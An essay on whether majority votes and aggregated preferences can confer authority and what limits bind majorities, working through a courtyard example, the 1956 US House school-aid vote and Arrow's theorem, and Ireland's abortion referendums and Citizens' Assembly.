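# Can Aggregated Public Preferences Justify Authority and Limit What Majorities Decide?

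## What is being asked of public preferences

Preference aggregation means combining what many people want into one decision. Elections and referendums do this, and some AI developers have tried versions of it to decide how their systems should behave. The method is appealing because groups often have to act even when argument hasn't settled their members' moral and political disagreements. Political philosophers have argued for centuries about what such a procedure can justify. In social choice theory, economists and mathematicians study how the counting works and where it fails.

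Suppose five neighbours share a courtyard behind a locked gate. Stray cats live there, and one of the neighbours, Ruth, feeds them. The other four propose a rule that nobody may put out food. All five discuss it for an evening and then vote, and the rule passes four to one. After the vote, Ruth believes as firmly as before that it is wrong to let animals starve when they have come to depend on people.

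Does the vote give the other four authority over Ruth, so that she now has a duty to stop? Does it resolve the conflict between her view and theirs, or only end the discussion? And is there anything the four may not decide? If they may ban the bowls, may they also vote to search her kitchen for cat food? Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Ruth might accept a duty to stop but insist that the vote didn't resolve the disagreement about the cats. She might come to think she was wrong about the cats but still deny that her neighbours can give her orders. Or she might concede both points and still deny that they may vote to search her kitchen.

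### The terms, in the courtyard

A preference is a person's ranking of options, whatever the reason for it. One neighbour ranks the ban first because the cats wake him at night, another because she can't stand the look of the bowls. Ruth ranks feeding first out of moral conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that every preference compares one option with another and belongs to somebody, so "Ruth prefers feeding" is different from the claim that feeding is better. A judgment is a person's belief that a claim is true or false. "The cats carry disease" expresses a judgment, and so does "letting them starve is wrong" if moral claims can be true.

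The distinction matters. If Ruth prefers feeding and her neighbour prefers the ban, their preferences conflict but they don't contradict each other, because both can be reporting their own preferences correctly. If she believes the ban is wrong and he believes it is not, at least one of them is mistaken, assuming there is a fact to be mistaken about.

A vote can express a preference or a judgement, and a show of hands does not reveal which. *Unveiling the Vote*, an article on the secret ballot, distinguishes a "preference ideal" of voting from a "judgement ideal" and finds some evidence that people often follow the judgement ideal even when they vote in secret. Social choice theory typically treats votes as self-interested preferences. *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* rejects six ways of reading a democratic vote as a preference and contrasts them with reading votes as statements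 about the common interest.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many individual rankings or judgments into one collective result. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a vote for the ban is +1 and a vote against it is −1. Majority rule adds up the votes and adopts the ban if the total is above zero. Here it is 4 − 1 = 3, so the ban passes. "Do whatever Ruth says" is also an aggregation rule, and under it the ban fails on the same votes. With five people who each vote yes or no, there are 2^5 = 32 possible patterns of votes. If each pattern can produce a yes, a no or a tie, there are 3^32, or about 1.85 quadrillion, possible rules. Nearly all of them are unreasonable, but somebody still has to choose one before anyone can say what the group has decided.

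The Pareto condition requires such rules to rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. If all five members of a group would rather have the gate mended than broken, the group's ranking must put the mended gate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists a weak form of the condition among those in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility result, which is related to the 1956 vote in the US Congress. Rejecting the condition seems unreasonable, but unanimity can count for little when people's reasons cannot all be sound. Suppose all five want to move the bins, two because they expect this to attract the cats and three because they expect it to drive them off.

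Authority is the standing to give directives that others have a duty to follow, even when they disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most theorists hold that a legitimate authority's directives give people reasons to act that do not depend on what the directives require. So if the vote has authority, Ruth has a reason to stop feeding the cats because the vote went that way, and her neighbours would have had a reason to put up with the bowls if it had gone the other way. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz adds that such a directive displaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise act on. On his account, Ruth should not reconsider the matter each evening when she sees a hungry cat.

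Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of exercising power over people, whether or not they have a duty to obey. Usage varies a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the main views: Max Weber used the word for people's belief in a regime, Raz ties it to authority, and John Rawls ties it to the justification of coercive power. The philosopher David Estlund distinguishes authority, the moral power to require action, from legitimacy, the permissibility of enforcing that requirement by coercion. The courtyard could also have legitimacy without authority. Perhaps the four are permitted to carry the bowls out to the street, but Ruth has no duty to stop filling them. She could then keep filling the bowls and they could keep removing them every evening, and nobody would be doing wrong.

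Coercion restricts a person's freedom to pursue her own ends. Taking the bowls away seems coercive, but Steingrüber and Baum (2025) hold that a restriction does not coerce people who can easily go elsewhere. Their paper, *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, is about whether the public should choose the norms that AI systems follow. A bowling club's dress code, for example, does not coerce a bowler who has other clubs to join. If Ruth can feed the same cats on the far side of the gate, the ban may not coerce her. A person who disagrees with a country's laws can rarely leave so easily.

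A right against the majority is a protected claim that a majority's preference alone is not enough to override. Ruth's claim to keep the others out of her kitchen is a plausible example. A four-to-one vote alone would not justify breaking down her door, but a gas leak might.

### Evidence, claims and authorisation

One reason to care what the five neighbours prefer is that their votes may be evidence of what is right. Suppose the question is whether the cats are a danger to health, and each neighbour independently has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly. The chance that at least three of the five are right is then about 68 per cent, which is better than any one of them alone. But if each person's chance is 40 per cent, the majority is right only about 32 per cent of the time. And if three of the four who favour the ban have copied the fourth, their votes add no evidence to his. These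 figures also apply only if the question has a correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum find this awkward for moral questions, since doubt about whether such questions have correct answers is part of why people vote on them.

Preferences can also matter as claims that deserve fair treatment. All five people have to live with the rule, so each has a claim to have their wishes considered, even if none of them has good judgment. Fairness may call for equal votes, or for something else, since people can have very different amounts at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would weight each vote by what the voter stands to gain or lose. If the ban is worth one unit to each of the four people who want it and feeding is worth six to Ruth, the weighted total is 4 − 6 = −2 and the ban fails. This method requires measuring those stakes, and Ruth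 has an incentive to exaggerate hers.

The remaining role is authorisation, in which people create a power to decide by agreeing to it or taking part in it. John Locke held that anyone who joins others in forming a political body becomes obliged to submit to the majority. If Ruth signed an agreement when she moved in that a majority would settle courtyard matters, the four have something very like a promise from her. Chapman (2014) takes a similar view of voting itself. She finds serious difficulties in the idea that voting is meaningful because it aggregates preferences, and treats the vote as a citizen's contribution to a shared project of self-rule.

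An argument for one of these roles does not establish another, though in ordinary political talk they run together all the time.

A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this theoretical authority from practical authority, whose directives are reasons to act. If the four are probably right about disease, Ruth ought to take their opinion seriously, but she doesn't owe them obedience for that reason. A vet across the road would know more than all five together, yet nobody thinks the vet may regulate the courtyard. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund acknowledges a similar worry that if good answers are what matter, the argument seems to lead to rule by a wise elite. He still thinks that part of democracy's value lies in applying intelligence to political problems.

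Giving each of the five neighbours one vote treats them fairly, but it does not establish whether cats carry disease, and a coin toss would also treat them alike. A fair scheme can also benefit people without obliging them to contribute. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker. He argued that a resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts does not for that reason owe the others a day at the microphone. Defenders of a duty of fairness reply that the loudspeaker is a poor model for the state, which supplies things people cannot do without, such as security. This reply has some force for states, but less for a rule about cat food.

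People's agreement to be bound by a vote is no evidence that its result will be wise. Ruth may have promised to go along with the vote while expecting it to go wrong half the time. She may even have agreed to an unfair arrangement. If she signed nothing, the others will have to infer her consent, probably from the fact that she stayed. David Hume compared this to inferring consent from a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer argued that if a window washer swings in through a boardroom window and proposes a meeting, the board's silence does not commit it to attend. Silence can count as an answer only if the person asking has the standing to put the question. Voting procedures need standing too. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, since any democratic procedure rests on assumptions about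 who takes part and how, and the procedure cannot itself justify them.

These roles affect whether a vote resolves a conflict. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the loser could learn from losing. Estlund's *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* opens with a passage in which Rousseau's outvoted citizen concludes that he "was in error" about the general will, meaning what the community as a whole wills. If Ruth could say that sincerely, no disagreement would remain. Heyd and Segal, a philosopher and an economist, think voting is attractive because it lets a group hold together while its members still disagree about substance. On their view, the discussion can stop for the night and Ruth can keep her opinion. She has a reason to change it only if the vote serves as evidence.

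### Where limits on a majority could come from

Suppose the four now propose to search the kitchen. Ruth could appeal to other preferences. The courtyard might have a rule that searches require all five votes, so her vote alone could block this one. Or a founding agreement the neighbours adopted years ago might put kitchens off limits. Such protections have the advantage that Ruth can point to something the others accepted.

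A supermajority requirement also protects the default, whatever it is. If searches were already the practice and ending them took all five votes, one neighbour who favoured searches could keep them going against Ruth and three allies. A default sometimes deserves this protection, as the presumption of innocence does in a criminal trial, but the reason is what the default itself protects. Relying on an earlier constitutional vote requires a separate explanation of why what people preferred then should outrank what they prefer now.

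The other possible source is a moral claim that holds whatever people prefer. Although Locke relied on consent, he thought it could not empower any authority to "destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects. Nozick and other writers in the same tradition treat natural rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, even when violating them would serve the goal better. Their critics reply that some ends, such as a minimally just society, are urgent enough to justify imposing on people without their consent.

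The difference between the two sources matters when a protection is repealed. Suppose the founding agreement protects kitchens, and the four follow its amendment procedure to remove that clause. Ruth loses her protection if it came from the earlier vote. But if the clause only recorded a claim she already had, the four would still wrong her by coming in. Neighbours who cannot agree about cats are unlikely to agree about which claims exist independently of a vote, so somebody will have to decide. One arrangement is judicial review, which gives courts the power to rule on whether laws respect constitutional rights.

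### The eight cases

Each of the eight cases adds one complication missing from the example of the courtyard cats, in which five people face a yes-or-no question. The US House of Representatives' 1956 vote on federal aid for school building involved more than two options, which makes it doubtful that a majority has a single will. Ireland's referendums on abortion put a deep moral disagreement to a national vote and test theories of why the losing side should accept the result. The economist Amartya Sen's example of two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* tests whether an individual right can survive when everyone prefers an outcome that overrides it. Quebec's Bill 21, which bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, raises the question of who should decide which rights limit a majority.

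The other four cases concern machines. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and it tests whether popular moral judgments are a sound basis for rules. Developers train AI models on people's comparisons between outputs, which amounts to an aggregation rule that nobody voted for. Some developers have invited the public to help write an AI constitution, the list of principles that shapes a model's behaviour, which raises the question of what a consultation can authorise. Citizens' assemblies on AI bring together ordinary people drawn by lottery to study an issue before they vote, and they test whether a sample can decide for everyone who did not take part.

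## The 1956 school aid vote: does a majority always have one will?

The courtyard vote had only two options, so whichever got more votes could fairly be called the majority's choice. With three options, there may be no such choice. Political scientists' favourite example is the 5 July 1956 vote in the US House of Representatives on whether the federal government should help the states build schools.

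Time magazine described the bill as providing $1.6 billion for 300,000 badly needed schoolrooms over four years. Two years earlier, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court had ruled racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional, and much of the South was refusing to comply. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Black Democrat from Manhattan, proposed an amendment denying the money to any state that failed to comply with the Court's decisions. The House adopted it by 225 votes to 192, according to *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* in Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. The House then rejected the amended bill by 224 votes to 194, so no state got any money, whether its schools were segregated or not. Finocchiaro and Jenkins give both vote counts in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*.

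The political scientist William Riker thought that a majority had wanted school aid that day and failed to get it. He sorted the members into three blocs and ranked each bloc's preferences among three options: the original bill, the amended bill and no bill. As the blog Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) retells it, Republicans opposed federal aid but supported integration, so they preferred no bill, then the amended one. Northern Democrats preferred the amended bill, then the original. Southern Democrats, on Riker's account, wanted the money but preferred no bill to one with Powell's amendment.

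| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |

No bloc had a majority alone, but any two together did. Northern and Southern Democrats preferred the original bill to no bill, Republicans and Northern Democrats preferred the amended bill to the original, and Republicans and Southern Democrats preferred no bill to the amended bill. So for each option, a majority preferred one of the others.

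This is a majority cycle. There is no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described the problem. Each bloc has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences are inconsistent because a different pair of blocs forms the majority in each comparison.

### How the order of votes picks the winner

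The House votes on an amendment first, then chooses between the winning version of the bill and no bill. If everyone votes sincerely, the amended bill beats the original and then loses to no bill, which matches what happened in 1956. If the House had first chosen between the original bill and no bill, the original would have won and then lost to the amended bill, and the states would have received the money on Powell's terms. If the House had first chosen between the amended bill and no bill, no bill would have won and then lost to the original.

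With these rankings, the option that enters the voting last always wins. Each member's preferences are the same under all three voting orders, so they can't explain why the results differ.

Some people had power over which votes took place. In March 1956 The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment* described President Eisenhower's school construction bill as moribund in the House Rules Committee, which controls when and on what terms most major bills reach the floor. Riker's three options also simplify the choice the House faced. On the day of the Powell vote, the House rejected a formula tying each state's aid to the federal taxes collected there, by 168 to 250 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 121*). It also refused to substitute the administration's own programme, by 158 to 262 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 123*). Some compromise that nobody proposed might have beaten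 all three of Riker's options.

### Two options: May's theorem

None of this can happen with two options. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result (a win for one side or a tie) and meets three further conditions. Anonymity means that the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote. Neutrality means that the rule favours neither option, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. Positive responsiveness means that if a voter moves towards an option that is winning or tied, that option must win.

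The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side counts. If the numbers are equal and every voter switches sides, the numbers stay the same, so the result must too. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for either side must break the tie in that side's favour, and further votes for that side can't undo this. In the notation from the courtyard, where each vote v is +1 or −1 and an abstention is 0, the result must be the sign of v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ.

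Only one of the 1.85 quadrillion rules available to the five neighbours, majority rule, meets May's conditions. "Do whatever Ruth says" violates anonymity, and requiring all five votes for a search violates neutrality because it favours not searching. May's theorem therefore supports majority rule only where people have reason to treat the two options alike, and Ruth would deny that searching her kitchen and leaving it alone should be treated alike.

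### Three options: Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, first published in 1950, rules out a large class of alternatives to pairwise majority voting for handling the school bill. Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking, which Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls social welfare functions. Suppose n people each rank at least three options, and let F be a rule that takes their rankings (R₁, …, Rₙ) and returns a collective ranking R. Arrow's conditions are as follows.

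- **Unrestricted domain:** F gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings. People may want whatever they like.
- **Collective rationality:** R compares every pair of options and is transitive. If R puts x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it puts x at least as high as z.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every person i ranks x above y, then R ranks x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if each person ranks x against y the same way in two sets of rankings, F ranks x against y the same way in both. How the House ranks the original bill against no bill can't depend on what members think of Powell's version.
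- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person i such that R ranks x above y whenever i does, for every x and y and whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule for a finite group of two or more people satisfies all five conditions. We can see why from the three blocs. A group is decisive if it gets its way on a pair of options whenever all its members agree and everyone else disagrees. By the Pareto condition, the group of all voters is decisive. Suppose Republicans and Northern Democrats together are also decisive. They all rank the amended bill above the original, so the collective ranking must too.

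Only Republicans rank no bill above the original bill. If the collective ranking also places no bill above the original, Republicans have prevailed alone against everyone else. Otherwise, the collective ranking places the original at least level with no bill. Since it also places the amended bill above the original, by transitivity it must place the amended bill above no bill. Only Northern Democrats rank the amended bill above no bill, so in this case they have prevailed alone. Either way, part of the decisive group has prevailed without the rest.

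Independence means that only people's rankings of a pair can decide between its two options, so the smaller group will prevail on that pair whatever anyone thinks of other options. A further step, which uses the Pareto condition, extends the group's power to every pair. The smaller group is therefore decisive too, and the same argument can split it again until only one person remains, who is a dictator.

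The theorem shows that every such rule violates some condition for at least one combination of rankings. Pairwise majority voting meets the Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship conditions but can produce a collective ranking that isn't transitive. The Borda count, which awards points by position in each ranking, violates independence. Arrow did not prove that failures are common or that all rules are equally bad, and his theorem doesn't cover procedures that use more information than rankings. Amartya Sen proved a related result, that the Pareto condition can conflict with individual liberty. Similar contradictions can arise when majorities vote on linked judgments.

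The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that a group is not a person, so there is no reason to expect its choices to form a consistent ranking. He has a point, but a consistent ranking also protects members from the effects of the agenda. Without one, the result can depend on the order in which someone puts the options to a vote, and members who lost because of that order have a complaint even if they don't believe that groups have minds.

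### Voting strategically and controlling the agenda

Northern Democrats could have got their second choice instead of their last by voting against Powell's amendment. The original bill would then have survived and, on Riker's rankings, beaten the alternative of no bill. Political scientists call this sophisticated voting, which means voting with later rounds in mind and not just the current pair of options.

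Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that practically any voting rule sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting a ranking. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from people's reported rankings, and at least three options can win. If nobody can ever get a better result by misreporting, the rule is dictatorial. Like Arrow's theorem, this result shows only that the problem arises for some combination of rankings. A voter who wants to take advantage of it must also know a good deal about how others will vote.

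Strategic voting makes it harder to infer preferences from a result. Finocchiaro and Jenkins point out that a bill's defenders can always defeat a hostile amendment if they vote strategically, so the success of Powell's amendment needs explaining. Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985) propose in *Farquharson and Fenno* that legislators operate in two arenas, the chamber and the constituency. A northern member might have known that voting against Powell's amendment would save the bill, but he would still have had to explain to Black voters at home why he had voted to fund segregated schools.

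The person who controls the agenda may have much more power than the House example suggests. In 1976 Richard McKelvey studied majority voting over policies that vary in two or more ways, such as the amount of aid and the conditions attached to it. He treated policies as points in a space and assumed that each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. A policy is safe from defeat only if any line drawn through it leaves no majority of ideal points on either side. Such a policy almost never exists when there are several dimensions. McKelvey proved that without one, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

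Two majority votes can take a group from an equal division of money to one in which a single member has nearly everything. Suppose three states share $90 million of school aid equally, $30 million each, and the delegate from the third state makes all the proposals. She first proposes nothing for the first state and $45 million each for the other two, which passes two to one. Then she proposes $1 million for the first state, nothing for the second and $89 million for her own. This also passes, because the first and third states both gain.

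The delegate's manoeuvre works only because the second state's delegate doesn't look one vote ahead. If he did, he would keep his $30 million. She also needs the power to stop the voting, because the other two could now vote to split the money between themselves. Legislatures limit such manoeuvres with rules about who may propose what, and when. These rules make results more stable, but they also affect which result wins.

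### Riker's case against the popular will

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker used these theorems to argue that populism is incoherent. By populism he meant the view, which he traced to Rousseau, that the result of a vote expresses the will of the people and has moral standing for that reason. Different reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, and no rule is uniquely fair. Even under a single rule, the result may reflect an agenda or strategic votes, and an observer who sees only the result usually can't tell. So Riker thought there is generally no fact about which policy the people have chosen.

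He still supported voting. On the view he called liberal, elections need only let people remove their rulers. Officials who may lose office have a reason to behave well, even if the vote that removes them expresses nobody's will in particular.

In 1986, the philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn questioned whether the threat of removal could discipline officials if election results mean as little as Riker claimed. If elections removed officials at random, an official would gain nothing by governing well. The threat works only if bad conduct makes defeat more likely, which requires votes to carry some information about what voters want or believe. Riker can reply that a loose connection between votes and what people want is enough. That seems right, but it gives up much of his conclusion, because the same connection might also give some standing to people's votes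 on policy.

A contest between two candidates also cannot produce a cycle, by May's theorem, but cycles can arise earlier, when parties choose the two candidates.

### Did the House have a cycle in 1956?

The House voted on the amended bill against the original and on the amended bill against no bill, but never on the original against no bill, so Riker had to infer how that vote would have gone. In the final vote, 194 members supported the amended bill and 224 opposed it. If all 194 would also have supported the original, it would still have needed 16 of the 224 for a majority. Riker assumed that Southern Democrats would supply those votes.

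Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers disputed this in 1990, and other political scientists later joined them. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, these critics used different methods but all doubted that most Southern Democrats had supported the school bill before Powell offered his amendment. That doubt has some background in an alliance of Republicans and Southern Democrats that, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Uphill Battle for Civil Rights on Capitol Hill*, had blocked many of President Truman's proposals some years earlier. If enough Southerners opposed federal aid in any form, passing no bill would have beaten both versions of the bill. It would then have been the Condorcet winner, and the House would have got what a majority wanted.

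The votes on the amendment may not all have been sincere either. At least 31 of the 225 members who voted for it did not vote for the amended bill. Some may have opposed aid but favoured integration, as Riker supposed. Others may have cared little for Powell's condition and voted for it because they expected it to defeat the bill. If just 17 of the 225 actually preferred the original bill to the amended one, then so did a majority of those voting. In that case, if Riker was also right about the Southern Democrats, the original bill was the Condorcet winner and lost because of strategic voting.

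Riker changed his explanation of the vote. Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, reports that Riker at first offered a natural cycle and strategic voting as alternative explanations. He later dropped the natural cycle, revised his estimates of what members wanted, and argued that the bill's supporters couldn't vote strategically because their constituents would have punished them. Mackie answers that the same members faced the same issue in 1957 and did vote strategically against the desegregation amendment. He thinks this refutes Riker's later version.

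The 1956 vote came four months before a general election and the 1957 vote didn't, so constituents may have been watching more closely the first time. The fate of the 1957 bill seems at least as revealing. A chronology in the Clarence Mitchell Papers' *Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation* records that the House killed the school bill even after defeating the anti-segregation amendment. We would expect this if school aid had no majority even without Powell's condition. But the House of 1957 had a somewhat different membership, so its vote doesn't establish what the previous House would have done.

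In 1960 the House added a Powell amendment to another school construction bill by 218 votes to 181 (Voteview, *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*), and this time it passed the amended bill. According to a newspaper page in Georgia Historic Newspapers (1960), the legislation was then stopped before it could reach a conference with the Senate, where leaders planned to remove Powell's condition. If members voted sincerely, the amended bill beat both the original bill and no bill, so it was the Condorcet winner and there was no cycle like the one the 1956 amendment may have created.

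The best evidence for Riker comes from party records he never saw. Before important votes, party leaders privately ask their members how they intend to vote and sort the answers from "yes" through "undecided" to "no". *Growing the Vote* (Evans 2011) describes thousands of pages of these whip counts, which survive from the mid-1950s on. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Evans and his colleagues found many Southern Democrats listed as "yes" or "leaning yes" on a straight vote on the 1956 bill, enough for it to pass easily. Evans and his colleagues concluded there had been a cycle.

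These records are also imperfect, because members were answering their own leaders and could say they were "leaning yes" without committing to a vote. Evans has no counts for the minority party from the 1950s, so the Republican votes in this calculation must come from another source. The whip counts make a majority for the original bill more likely than Riker's critics allowed, but they don't show whether the members who voted for Powell's amendment sincerely supported it.

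### How common are cycles?

Mackie's larger complaint is that Riker built a theory of democracy on a handful of historical cases that fail under scrutiny. Mathematical estimates of how often cycles occur depend heavily on assumptions about voters. If all six possible rankings of three options are equally likely, a large electorate has no Condorcet winner about 9 per cent of the time, and the figure rises with the number of options. But real voters share parties, interests and ways of seeing an issue, which often makes cycles less likely.

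Finocchiaro and Jenkins looked for cases like Powell's in every House roll call from 1953 to 2004. The House defeated 134 measures on a recorded final vote in those years, and only 26 of these had earlier gained an amendment by a recorded vote. They placed members on a two-dimensional map derived from their voting records and checked whether different coalitions had formed on the amendment and on final passage. They then studied the most promising cases individually and found five that looked like true "killer amendments", including Powell's.

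Five cases in half a century is few, but the search could miss cycles. Leaders may keep a bill off the floor if they expect a hostile amendment, and strategic voting can defeat one that is offered. The cases found are also hard to confirm, since members rarely vote on a bill in its original form after amending it. The evidence supports Mackie's view that visible cycles are unusual, but gives less support to the stronger claim that agendas rarely determine outcomes.

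### Keeping politics on one line

Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, found in the 1940s that cycles disappear if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has an ideal option and likes others less the further they lie from it in either direction. Suppose five members with such preferences are deciding only how much to spend on schools, and their ideal amounts are nothing, $0.4 billion, $1 billion, $1.6 billion and $2 billion. The median, $1 billion, is the Condorcet winner. It beats any larger amount because three members want $1 billion or less, and it beats any smaller amount because three want $1 billion or more.

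Selecting the median also removes the incentive to lie. If the member who wants $1.6 billion claimed to want $5 billion, the median would stay where it is. If he claimed to want $0, he could only move the result further from $1.6 billion.

Riker's three blocs can't fit this pattern. When three options lie along a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. But each option is some bloc's last choice, so none can go in the middle. Powell's amendment had brought a second issue, race, into a dispute about money.

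Black's solution gives up Arrow's unrestricted domain. This requires no intervention if people's preferences are already single-peaked, but otherwise someone has to keep the extra issue out of the vote. A House rule against attaching conditions to spending might have given the 1956 bill a clear majority, but only by preventing members from voting on whether the money should go to segregated schools. Such a rule can produce a stable result while disadvantaging the people whose complaint it excludes.

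### Counting how much people care

Rankings don't show how strongly people hold their preferences. A Republican who mildly preferred no bill to the amended one counts the same as a Northern Democrat who was desperate for new schools. Suppose the three blocs are equal in size and their members score each option from 0 to 10 instead of ranking them. Republicans give no bill 10, the amended bill 4 and the original 0. Northern Democrats give the amended bill 10, the original 7 and no bill 0. Southern Democrats give the original 10, no bill 8 and the amended bill 0. Adding one score from each bloc gives 18 for no bill, 17 for the original and 14 for the amended bill. Totals always form a consistent ranking, so there is no longer a cycle.

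Adding scores requires that they be comparable between people, so that a 7 from a member in Chicago means the same as a 7 from a member in Atlanta. Measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough, because Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's problem remains if each person's welfare has its own scale. If the Northern Democrats' score for the original bill were 9 instead of 7, the original would win by 19 to 18. Nobody can measure feelings precisely enough to settle a difference of two points, and both sides would have a reason to exaggerate.

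Adding up the scores also raises a moral problem. The Southern Democrats' low score for the amended bill reflects hostility to integrated schools, and the stronger that hostility is, the more it affects the sum. Even a perfect measurement of its intensity wouldn't show that the hostility ought to count.

### Authority when several outcomes have an equal claim

Suppose the whip counts are right and there was a cycle. A member who voted against the amended bill could tell a parent in an overcrowded school district that a majority preferred no bill to the amended one. The parent could reply that a majority preferred the original bill to no bill. Powell could tell them both that a majority preferred his version to the original. All three would be right, so we can't justify the authority of any of the three outcomes by saying it was what the majority wanted.

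Rousseau's outvoted citizen concludes from the count that he was mistaken about the general will. Here, a different order of votes would have led him to a different conclusion without anyone changing their opinion. In a cycle, the final result alone is therefore poor evidence of what is best, even if every vote was a sincere judgment.

Authority based on a fair procedure is less vulnerable to this problem. An authority's directives bind whatever their content, so the result doesn't need to be the only one that could have won. If members accepted the House's rules before they knew which bills would come up, they have a reason to accept the results, including those that a different order of votes would have changed. Locke's promise to submit to the majority then has to be a promise to submit to a particular way of voting, including the agenda.

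The choice of agenda therefore needs justifying too. A chairman who learns everyone's rankings and then picks the order of votes comes close to picking the outcome himself, and the losers have little reason to treat it as the group's decision. A standing rule avoids this abuse but may still favour one side. The House puts the status quo last, so when members vote sincerely and there is a cycle like Riker's, the status quo wins every time. This repeatedly disadvantages people who need the law changed relative to those who are content with it.

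None of this shows what the House was entitled to put to a vote. If the original bill had been voted on last, Riker's majorities would have funded segregated schools through a regular procedure. Black pupils would still have had the constitutional claim that the Supreme Court had recognised two years earlier, whichever of the three options won.

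## Ireland's abortion referendums: why should the losing side accept the result?

Ireland's two main referendums on abortion showed clearly what the majority wanted, whereas nobody can be sure which school bill a majority of the House wanted in 1956. Irish voters had a yes-or-no choice in 1983 and again in 2018, and both times one side won by about two to one. But the 2018 vote undid the 1983 vote, and both times many on the losing side believed that the majority had voted against a fundamental right.

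Abortion was already a crime in Ireland when the country voted on the Eighth Amendment on 7 September 1983. The amendment added Article 40.3.3° to the constitution, in which the state "acknowledges the right to life of the unborn" and undertakes to defend it as far as practicable, with due regard to the mother's equal right to life. According to referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution Bill, 1982*, 841,233 people voted for the clause and 416,136 against it, on a turnout of 53.67 per cent. Supporters made up 66.9 per cent of valid votes and about 36 per cent of the registered electorate. Only another referendum can change the Irish constitution, so after the vote parliament could not change the clause on its own.

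In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the clause allowed an abortion when the pregnancy endangered the woman's life, including through suicide. Voters refused to remove the suicide ground later that year, by 65.35 per cent to 34.65, and again in 2002, by 50.42 to 49.58, a margin of 10,556 votes, according to *Summary of Referendums*. Some opponents of abortion voted no in 1992 because the proposal still allowed abortions that would save the woman's life, while other people voted no because they thought it allowed too few abortions. The two refusals therefore don't show that most voters agreed with the court.

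### The Citizens' Assembly and the 2018 vote

In 2016 the Irish parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members of the public, chaired by the judge Mary Laffoy. A polling company, Red C, recruited the members to fit quotas for age, gender, social class and region. According to the Assembly's *Selection of Members*, nobody could apply to join, and the organisers excluded anyone who had campaigned for an interest group on the Assembly's topics or intended to. People who merely held opinions could take part. Red C replaced 24 members in the first few months. Laffoy then stopped the replacements because newcomers would have missed too much, so only 95 members were due at the final meeting on abortion.

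The Assembly spent five of its twelve weekends on the Eighth Amendment (Carnegie UK, *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland*, 2026). Members heard from 25 experts, 17 campaigning and representative groups, and six women whose pregnancies the amendment had affected. In April 2017 they held a series of secret ballots (Citizens' Assembly, 2017). They voted 79 to 12 against keeping the amendment as it was, 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than delete it, and 51 to 38 to recommend new wording that would authorise parliament to legislate.

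On the last ballot, 64 per cent of members said that abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons. Of these, 48 per cent wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 44 per cent wanted 22 weeks and 8 per cent wanted no limit. Of everyone who voted, roughly 36 per cent opposed unrestricted abortion, 31 per cent wanted it up to 12 weeks, 28 per cent up to 22 weeks and 5 per cent throughout pregnancy. No position had a majority. But if these preferences were single-peaked, like the ones Duncan Black studied, the median member wanted 12 weeks, and that limit would have beaten each of the other positions in a head-to-head vote. Parliament later chose the same limit.

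A parliamentary committee considered the recommendations and concluded in December 2017 that the clause should be removed. On 25 May 2018 voters agreed by 1,429,981 to 723,632, or 66.4 per cent to 33.6, on a turnout of 64.13 per cent. The replacement wording in referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018* reads: "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy." It mentions no right of the woman or of the unborn, and leaves the rules to parliament.

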